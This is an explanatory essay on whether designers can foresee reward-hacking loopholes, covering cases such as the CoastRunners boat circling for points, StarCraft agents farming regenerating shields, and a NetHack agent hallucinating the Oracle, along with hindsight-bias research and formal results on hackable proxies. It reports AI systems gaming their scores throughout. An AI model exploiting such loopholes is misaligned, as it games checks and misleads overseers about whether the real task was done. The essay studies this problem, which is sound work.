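# Foreseeing loopholes in AI experiments: what designers can anticipate, and how much care an irreversible run demands

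## Loopholes and what designers have missed

People who train AI systems can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they score something they can measure, such as points in a game or the number of tests a program passes, and hope that a high score will mean a good result. A loophole is a gap in a task's scoring or environment that lets a system score well without doing what its designers intended. Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, is a system's use of a loophole to obtain reward. Researchers have described cases since at least the 1990s, and many of the loopholes seem obvious once someone has pointed them out. It is harder to tell whether the designers could have foreseen them, and that question matters more when a failed attempt does irreversible damage.

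### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case involving the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Their team was using the game for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the program's policy. Most human players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

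Training produced a policy that had little to do with racing. The boat enters an isolated lagoon and turns in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over three targets just as they reappear. Although it catches fire, crashes into other boats and goes the wrong way along the track, it scores on average 20 percent higher than human players.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose the course holds N targets worth p points each, and a boat that races collects each target once, for a total of Np points. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every T seconds, a boat that circles for H seconds scores about 3pH/T points, which exceeds the racing score once H is greater than NT/3. Because the racing score is capped while the circling score keeps growing, circling scores more in a long enough game, whatever the values of N and p.

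Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, class the fault as bad reward shaping, which means rewarding a system for steps toward a goal in a way that changes which policy is best. They note that "potential-based" shaping avoids this, a result researchers had known since 1999. The designer gives every position s a value Φ(s), for instance the distance covered along the course, and rewards a move from s to s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that circles back to its starting point then receives a total of zero, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The targets in CoastRunners plainly fail this test, but the team did not design them. It used a scoring scheme that the game's makers had built for people, who know without being told that they are supposed to finish the race.

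The designers wanted the boat to finish the race (the true objective), but they trained it on its score (the proxy). OpenAI observed that designers often end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because the true objective is hard to capture. A run here means one execution of a training process, test, experiment or deployment. After the boat's run, the team could watch the video, change the scoring and train again. A run is irreversible if nobody can undo its worst outcome or correct it by trying again.

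The boat race also shows the difference between expecting some loophole of a given kind and naming the one the system will use. To expect the kind, it was enough to know that the game rewarded hitting targets and the team wanted a race. The team understood this general problem by the time it published the boat race, since its post refers readers to its own research paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for a longer treatment. The particular loophole involved three targets in a lagoon, and to predict it someone would have had to study the map and notice that the targets come back. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the boat probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had lacked a lagoon.

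### What the designers lacked

In some recorded cases, people working on the experiment had the missing knowledge, but nobody had written it down. In the clearest example, a team that included Martin Riedmiller worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a trained network could match them. The first successful network held the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller recalled in an interview, which Dharna and colleagues reprint in part, that the physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again because they feared the machine would at some point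 break. The team then trained a new controller without access to those coils.

The designers could have foreseen this loophole by asking any of the physicists which coils the controller may use, and how hard. The answer was so familiar to the physicists that they saw no reason to bring it up. In Riedmiller's account, a human engineer would never have used the coils that way.

The same thing happened repeatedly in digital evolution, where designs vary at random, a formula called a fitness function scores them, and the best ones supply the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes a search for optical lens systems that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms,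 and the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next search returned excellent scores but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Designers may therefore have to consult the expert more than once, because each time the expert mentions only what the latest absurd result brings to mind.

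Designers could have found other loopholes by inspecting the environment with the scoring in mind. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning program controls each unit of a small army. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units' shields as well as to their health. Units of one of the game's races, the Protoss, have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained policies repeatedly held off from destroying Protoss units, let their shields recover, and shot at them again. Shield regeneration is an ordinary rule of the game, and a designer who had asked whether each rewarded quantity could come back would have caught this loophole, as well as the one involving the boat's targets.

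Asking that question would not have revealed another gap in the same benchmark. Jakob Foerster, who worked on it with Samvelyan, recalls that rewards were rising and the team took this for progress. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had left the area in which the learning programs controlled them. The computer player built into StarCraft II then took over and fought the battle fairly well. Samvelyan's team changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the repair of the shield loophole, but Foerster places it in the first experiments without reward shaping, so the order is uncertain. The rule for who controls a unit beyond the boundary was in the software between the learning programs and the game, so a designer could not have found it by reading the scoring formula.

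One of the oldest examples is Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures, whose bodies were made of connected blocks and evolved along with their movements. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and measured fitness as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed without any need for limbs, and some creatures traveled further by adding a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before the measurement began. A designer could have predicted the loophole with school physics, but only after realizing that the search could choose the creatures' height.

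Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump on a different simulator, and his case shows that a designer who knows what kind of loophole to expect can still miss a particular one. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures turned into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then switched to a measure meant to make towers useless, the distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. The scores of some creatures rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air.

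Other loopholes depended on a feature of the world that nobody had thought relevant. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported the standard example in 2002. They set an evolutionary search to build an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a regular wave, from transistors on a reconfigurable board. They withheld capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm. Their scoring rewarded any measurable output, then closeness to 25,000 cycles per second, then steadiness. One circuit came near a perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated wildly. The search had produced a radio receiver that used the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals happened to be stable enough over the two milliseconds that the scoring sampled.

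Bird and Layzell designed their experiment to let the search draw on physical properties that no engineer had modelled. They foresaw this kind of result, and even hoped for it, but the specific result still surprised them. A designer could have predicted part of it on paper, because a score that rewards any output and checks steadiness over two milliseconds will accept things that are not oscillators. It is much harder to foresee that the computers in the room would supply the signal.

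Designers would have missed some of these loopholes in any reasonable inspection. A team at the University of Freiburg trained a program to play the arcade game Q*bert, and it found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blink, the level never ends and the score rises rapidly. Its score approached a million, while the previous best was around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

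A loophole can also go unexploited for years because the systems in use are too weak to find it. In a benchmark based on the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that was scored as succeeding in 40 percent of attempts, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which in NetHack causes hallucinations that make monsters appear as other creatures. Sooner or later one appeared as the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as finding the Oracle. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had never found this trick, and Klissarov's team suspected that its own method explored more thoroughly. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that when a specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that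 a poorer one would miss. So if older systems found no loophole in a task, that is only weak evidence that newer ones won't.

Publishing a loophole also does not reliably protect the next designer. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues ran a search for gaits of a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought no gait could have zero contact on all six feet, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The story was in print twice by 2020. Some years later Sumeet Batra and colleagues ran a similar search on a simulated humanoid and also thought zero foot contact was out of reach. They had removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso sinks too low, and the humanoid fell over immediately and slid along on its hips with its hands in the air. The two surprises were nearly the same, though neither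 did any harm because both teams were looking for unusual gaits.

### Two collections of surprises

Most of these stories come from two collections, and the way their editors gathered them limits what they can prove. Lehman and colleagues published one of the collections in 2020. They sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone who had co-written a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people who tell the stories are also responsible for their accuracy. The aim was to preserve stories that had until then passed by word of mouth in laboratories and at conferences, where they could be lost or embellished.

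*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel with several of the same people involved, appeared in August 2026 and extends the search to the rest of machine learning. Its 26 accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16, the scientists tell the story first-hand and for the first time. Dharna and colleagues took the rest from public interviews, blog posts and papers, and in some cases wrote to the people involved for details. They mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, and kept to surprises that arose while researchers were pursuing something else.

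Not all of the accounts concern loopholes. Twelve of the 26 appear under the heading of reward hacking, and others in the chapters on language models and on science belong there in substance. But the collection also includes AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a quantum optics experiment that proved sound although its programmer had thought it impossible. The older collection likewise mixes cheats with legitimate solutions that went beyond what anyone expected. All of the stories describe surprises, but whether a surprise is a loophole depends on what the designers wanted.

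The more serious limit for judging foresight is that nobody submitted the loopholes that designers foresaw and closed before the run, since these don't make good anecdotes. If F is the number of those loopholes and M is the number that designers missed, the share they catch is F/(F + M). Both collections contain only a hand-picked part of the missed loopholes, so the same stories would fit either a field that catches nine loopholes in ten or one that catches none.

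Some loopholes count as neither foreseen nor missed, because a rule with another purpose happens to close them. For example, ending a walking trial when the torso sinks too low prevents the hip-sliding gait, which appeared as soon as Batra's team removed that rule. Designers adopted the rule to save computing time and make learning more stable, so the fact that it closes this loophole is not evidence that they foresaw it.

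M is incomplete as well. The StarCraft team's reward curve looked healthy, and the problem became apparent only when somebody watched the units move. A team that never watches would have no such problem to report. Other cases go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues remark, papers usually present the final successful experiments as though they were the only ones, and reviewers tend to punish authors who do otherwise. Lehman and colleagues also rely on researchers' own reports of how surprised they were. They propose surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are, though that would rest on self-report too. They also ask readers for some leeway because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it.

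The collections do support the more modest claim that a few kinds of loophole recur across very different methods. They also include testimony from people with long experience. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. Lehman and colleagues find that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a search will do but still get comical results in new simulations. Both statements are consistent with developers being good at predicting the kinds of loophole that will occur but unreliable at predicting the specific ones. Both are practitioners' judgments, and neither is quantified.

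### Three views of the missed loophole

One could argue that the designers should have foreseen these loopholes. The targets in CoastRunners reappear on screen, shields regenerate in every game with Protoss units, and a physicist down the corridor knew about the coils. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to adopt an adversarial mindset and look for ways a system could exploit design decisions that seem innocuous, which assumes that such foresight is possible at least some of the time. The argument is strongest for loopholes that designers would have found by asking a specific question. It is weakest for Q*bert, where it means blaming the Freiburg team for not knowing something the game's developers didn't know either. Anyone making the argument must also explain why the right question should have occurred to anyone before the answer was known.

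Designers can foresee some loopholes before running an experiment, although many researchers would reply that surprise is unavoidable and that running the experiment is how one finds out. Much of the work does proceed that way. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe dense reward functions, which give feedback at many steps and not only upon success, as the product of ad hoc trial and error by experts. Lehman and colleagues cite the well-known result that for many computer programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That result rules out a general method for all programs, but designers can still predict much about a particular one. For example, they can work out without training a boat that three targets which keep coming back will in time outscore a course full of targets that a racer hits once. The result is still a reason for caution, because a designer who has found no loophole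 has not shown that there is none.

The remaining view makes the answer depend on how much harm a failure would do, because trial and error requires failures that one can recover from. In a video game, a failure wastes an afternoon of computing, and the exploit itself is often the quickest way to learn what was wrong with the scoring. Dharna and colleagues warn that flaws which are tolerable in simulation can be dangerous in deployed scientific and engineering settings. The tokamak shows where that danger begins, although the physicists there learned of the problem with their machine still intact. On this view, the boat-race team did nothing wrong by running first, but a team about to connect a trained controller to a real reactor should have asked its physicists about the coils beforehand. The view does not by itself settle how much more that team should have done, or how it should have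 handled hazards that no question would have revealed.

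## Why a loophole looks obvious afterwards

Anyone who asks today whether OpenAI's team should have foreseen the lagoon in CoastRunners already knows about it. Psychologists have studied the effect of such knowledge for fifty years, and they distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. A reviewer who thinks that anyone could have seen the lagoon coming may be showing hindsight bias. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time, as when a reviewer accepts that nobody could have foreseen the lagoon but still thinks less of the team because the boat caught fire.

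### Fischhoff's experiments

The research began with Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, along with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids, against British commanders used to the plains.

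A comparison group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a closing sentence that presented one of the endings as the real one, which for three of the four groups was false. Fischhoff then asked everyone how probable each ending had been in the light of the passage. Among the English-speaking students, the average answers were:

| Ending | Estimate without any report | Estimate after reading that this ending occurred |
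|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The right-hand column adds up to about 171 percent. Only one of the endings could occur, so the passage cannot have made all four that likely. Fischhoff tested four events, two of them twice, and in all 24 comparisons people rated an ending as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told roughly doubled an ending's odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), with the largest effect on endings that had seemed least likely. A particular loophole is usually one of these unlikely outcomes, since many things could go wrong in a run and each of them is improbable.

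The reports also changed which facts the students considered important. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students in the Hebrew-speaking group rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 on a seven-point scale if they had read no ending, 5.8 if they had read of a British victory, and 4.1 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, the reappearing targets in CoastRunners were one detail of the game among hundreds until the run made them stand out.

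Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people who try to make sense of an outcome notice the facts that fit it, and forget, play down or reinterpret the rest. They then use this revised set of facts to estimate how likely the outcome was. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the wrong turns possible from the entrance.

Asking people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. He asked another class to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People who judge designers after a failure are in much the same position as that class.

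People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. When the same people tried to recall their forecasts between two weeks and six months after the trips, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A designer who sincerely remembers doubting a reward function may therefore be mistaken.

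### How strong the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. This corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates are normally distributed, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. Both analyses found larger effects for trivia questions. A review of a failed training run is more like a case history, so the effect there may well be smaller than the average.

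FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the original work and two failures. In the 2021 success, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's "ignore the outcome" experiment with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered a plan in advance and ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, has a nearly identical description and may rest on the same data.

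Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff that is closer to judging loopholes, because its participants judged scientific experiments. Some people read an experiment's design together with its first result, and others considered the same result only as a possibility. Those who knew the result were more confident that repetitions would produce it again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect in the repeat as 0.40 standard deviations, with 608 participants. The bias appears to be real but moderate, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a reviewer's criticism merely because the reviewer knew the outcome.

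### The flood in Duluth

A moderate shift in probability can still reverse a verdict when the case is close. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris caught under the bridge could dam the river and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent. The participants had to estimate that chance. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never the height of the new bridge.

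One group heard this evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The rest heard the same witnesses at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge instructed them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision. At the hearing, 24 percent of participants chose to hire the operator, but at the trial, 57 percent held that the city should have hired one.

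Fischhoff's doubling of the odds would be enough to produce such a reversal. If news of a flood doubles the odds, someone who would have put the chance at 6 percent beforehand now puts it at about 11 percent, and so crosses the line. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham make a similar point about their small average effect. They estimate that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome they learn of, and might change none.

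The Duluth experiment has weaknesses. A trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not, and the mock jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof. Participants who reached the same verdict gave similar probabilities whether or not they knew of the flood, so some may have chosen the verdict first and then a probability to match it.

The gap between the groups also doesn't show which one judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that haven't happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. People made this error before Nixon's trips, when more of the events they thought extremely unlikely or impossible occurred than their forecasts implied. If designers similarly underestimate the risk of a loophole in their own scoring, a critic with hindsight may judge that risk more accurately than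 they did.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey ran five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions or gambles for money and learned the outcomes. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave better ratings when the outcome was good. One of the original studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and came to the same conclusion.

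Baron and Hershey's students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Their ratings are hard to defend, because the outcome could not tell them anything more about what the decision maker had known. Suppose two teams train the same controller after the same checks, and a chance difference between the runs leads one policy to damage a machine while the other works. Someone who knows everything about both teams' preparations has no reason to rate their decisions differently. Because of the same bias, poorly prepared teams attract little criticism as long as nothing goes wrong.

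### When a failure is evidence of carelessness

Reviewers seldom know everything the designers knew and did. In that case a failure does carry information about the designers, and it would be wrong to ignore it. Imagine 1,000 teams, half of them careful and half careless. Careful teams fail 1 percent of the time and careless teams 10 percent. Among the 500 careful teams 5 will fail, and among the 500 careless ones 50 will, so 50 of the 55 failures come from careless teams. Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer:

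P(careless | failure) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

A reviewer who knows nothing else about the team should therefore go from 50 percent to about 91 percent confidence that it was careless. A success lowers that confidence only from 50 to about 48 percent, because even careless teams succeed nine times in ten.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, makes a related argument. It criticizes courts for not systematically treating outcomes as possible evidence of how probable an event had been or how well someone had decided. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. He considers a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway. She cannot be sure she weighed the earlier evidence correctly. If she made a mistake, the news that a train did derail makes it more likely that her estimate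 was too low than too high, so she is right to raise it somewhat.

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a post on an online forum, applies a similar argument to memories of one's own forecasts. Suppose a designer cannot remember whether she gave a loophole a 10 percent or a 30 percent chance, and thinks both equally likely. Her best guess at her old forecast is 20 percent. If her forecasts are usually accurate, loopholes appear three times as often after she has said 30 percent as after she has said 10. Once the loophole appears, the chance that she had said 30 percent is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75 percent, and her best guess rises to 25 percent. A commenter objected that a past probability is not the same as the new one. That is true, but the loophole's appearance changes only her estimate of what her old forecast was.

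Fischhoff allowed for some of this in 1975. A judge who had seen four wars just like the one in the passage, and knew that the Gurkhas had won two of them, could reasonably raise the probability of a Gurkha victory after learning that they had won this one too. Fischhoff doubted that such learning explained his results, but his first experiment cannot show how much of the 10.8-point shift was reasonable. The 171 percent total proves that the groups cannot all have been right about the passage, though each may have been reasonable given what its members had read.

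A failed run is stronger evidence of carelessness when careless teams fail much more often than careful ones. The 91 percent figure assumes that they fail ten times as often. If careful teams failed 60 percent of the time and careless teams 80 percent, a failure would raise the probability of carelessness only from 50 to 57 percent. Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, which suggests that the smaller ratio is more realistic for ordinary training runs. A reviewer should also estimate these failure rates from other cases, because basing them on how obvious this loophole looks would bring hindsight bias back into the calculation.

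The team's records matter as well. Suppose they show that the designers consulted the right experts and inspected the environment, so that before considering the failure a reviewer would put the chance of carelessness at 1 percent. The failure then raises it to about 9 percent. The update becomes biased if the reviewer also reads the records more harshly because of the failure, since that counts the failure twice.

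The 91 percent figure, even if well founded, concerns the team's general level of care, not whether a careful team would have foreseen the loophole that occurred. The Q*bert bug would have been nearly impossible to predict even if the Freiburg team had been careless in every respect.

### Remedies

Warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias. Half of the mock jurors in the Duluth trial also heard the judge caution them about hindsight and ask them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Of that half, 56.0 percent found against the city, compared with 57.7 percent of the others. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies with measures to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, show smaller effects. Fischhoff concludes in his review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people to reconstruct their past perspective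 might reduce the bias.

Listing alternative outcomes is one way to do that. Kellogg School of Management (2012) reports that the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs recommend "considering the opposite". Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the studies where this worked, participants had to give reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts in their favour, whereas the jurors in their own study only had to think about other outcomes. Even in the successful studies, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Before judging the loophole that occurred, a reviewer of a failed run could write down a dozen others that the design seemed to allow, with the evidence for each. If several look equally plausible but never appeared, the designers may have had good reason to expect some loophole, but not that particular one.

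A forecast written down before the run doesn't have to be remembered. The designer who was unsure whether she had said 10 or 30 percent could look it up rather than infer it from the outcome. However, writing predictions down may not make results feel less obvious. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested whether researchers who register their plans in advance are less prone to the bias, and found no relation. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they surveyed 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences, and the correlation between registering a study and finding its results expected was −0.01. The survey relied on the scientists' own reports of how expected their results were. Its finding doesn't affect the main benefit of a written forecast, which is that other people can check it.

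A more direct test is to use reviewers who do not know the result. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge the precautions before they learn of the harm. They think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but jurors would probably guess that an accident had occurred, since otherwise there would be no trial. Reviewers of AI experiments would likewise suspect a failure if they saw only designs that had failed. An organizer could mix in designs that had worked, give reviewers the scoring code and environment as they stood before the run, and ask them to name specific loopholes.

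The share of reviewers who find the loophole gives a rough measure of how foreseeable it was. It tends to overstate foreseeability, because the reviewers are told to look for loopholes and the designers may never have thought to do so. Small panels also leave much uncertainty. If none of 20 reviewers finds the loophole, the share of similar reviewers who would find it could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For a famous case such as CoastRunners, the test won't work on anyone who has read about the boat.

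In a premortem, the designers imagine before the run that the project has already failed, and explain why. For a training run, they might imagine that the policy has reached a record score but is useless, and work out how it got the points. People find it easy to explain outcomes they already know, and a premortem makes use of this while the design can still change.

A 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington compared the explanations people give when they treat an event as certain or uncertain, and as past or future. It did not check those explanations against what later happened, and people who give more reasons, or more detailed ones, have not necessarily found the right ones. The study therefore does not support the claim, which advocates of the method often credit to it, that the method makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

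Markman and Dyczewski write in *Mental Simulation* that thinking ahead can reveal obstacles but can also distort people's predictions of how likely events are. A team that has just explained one failure in vivid detail may overrate its probability and focus its effort there. A premortem is therefore better for finding possible failures to check than for estimating risks, and it can find only those that someone in the room can imagine.

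## Why no list of loopholes is complete, and safeguards that do not need one

A team that lists a dozen ways its run could go wrong can close those loopholes, but it can't tell from the list how many remain. Mathematical work on reward hacking suggests that almost any proxy still has at least one, at least under a strict definition of a loophole.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. They take a set of policies that a system might end up with and compare how the proxy and the true objective rank them. The pair is hackable if some change of policy within the set raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. Suppose there are three policies:

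| Policy | True objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Switching from C to B raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true objective from 3 to 2, so this pair is hackable. Training that begins at A and keeps improving the proxy might go to C first and then to B. The designers would first see both measures rise, and if they stopped checking the true objective at C, they would miss its fall. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

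If the proxy had scored the policies 1, 2 and 2, the pair would be unhackable, because B and C would tie and no change that raised the proxy score would lower the true one. A proxy can therefore be cruder than the true objective and still be safe.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is really worth one point, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives one point for every room is also unhackable. But if the kitchen were worth 3, that proxy would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen. So the same proxy can be safe for one household and unsafe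 for another that values a clean kitchen somewhat more.

These proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. The main theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true objective are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions but nothing about how the environment works.

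The proxy that scored 1, 2 and 2 shows why randomness matters. Suppose the system tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows C with probability 0.75 and A with probability 0.25. On average it earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 on the true objective and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 on the proxy. Policy B earns 2 on both, so switching from the mixture to B raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. This happens because B is halfway between the worst and best policies on the true objective but ties with the best on the proxy. Whenever a policy's position between the worst and best policies differs on the two measures, some mixture of those two policies falls between its two positions.

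A policy that picks its action afresh at every step cannot remember a coin toss, so Skalse and colleagues need another argument for that case. They write a policy's score as a sum,

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions usually counting for less. A small change in the policy shifts these frequencies a little. Unless the two reward functions favour exactly the same shifts, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem therefore covers any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. One such set contains only the policies that come within a given margin of the highest possible proxy score, so a team cannot escape the result by considering only well-trained policies.

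Closing a loophole changes the proxy, but the new proxy will still put at least one pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks every policy as the true objective does. A designer who could write down that entire ranking would not need a proxy.

The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true objective, there is some unhackable proxy that neither copies its ranking nor scores all policies alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the frequencies F of the different policies must not all lie on one line. The condition always fails when there are only two policies, and a proxy that does not tie them must either rank them as the true objective does or reverse the order. Even when the condition holds, the exception is of limited use to a designer, because it guarantees that some safe proxy exists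 without showing that the designer's own proxy is safe.

A correct score is not enough if the simulator is wrong. The physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms scored the right quantity but used a faulty energy model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to cases where two policies rank one way in the simulator and the other way in reality. It proves that these reversals are essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies, and that the conditions that let finite sets avoid the problem with rewards are not enough here. The paper does derive a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a system may plan, within which no reversal exceeds a chosen tolerance.

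None of this shows that training will find a loophole, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a pair of policies even if the two differ only slightly, or if training would never reach one of them. It also counts cases in which the overlooked policy is very good. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and get a poor dishwashing score, though this is not a realistic concern. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but calls it particularly strict. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small differences and weighting each pair by the chance that training reaches it, which would require knowing a lot about training. They also mention an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking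 in five of nine settings. The theorem justifies expecting some flaw in a proxy, but it doesn't help designers find the particular flaw that a run will expose.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Which flaw a system exploits depends partly on how good it is at raising its score, and a better system is harder to predict in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected a Vinge story about a superhumanly intelligent character, saying that nobody could write such a story.

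*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they built it to play better than they did, but they could still expect it to win.

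Suppose a chess player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make next, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. She makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If a move she thought unlikely comes from RandomBlue, she should conclude that it is probably a blunder, but if it comes from Deep Blue, that it is probably stronger than she had realised.

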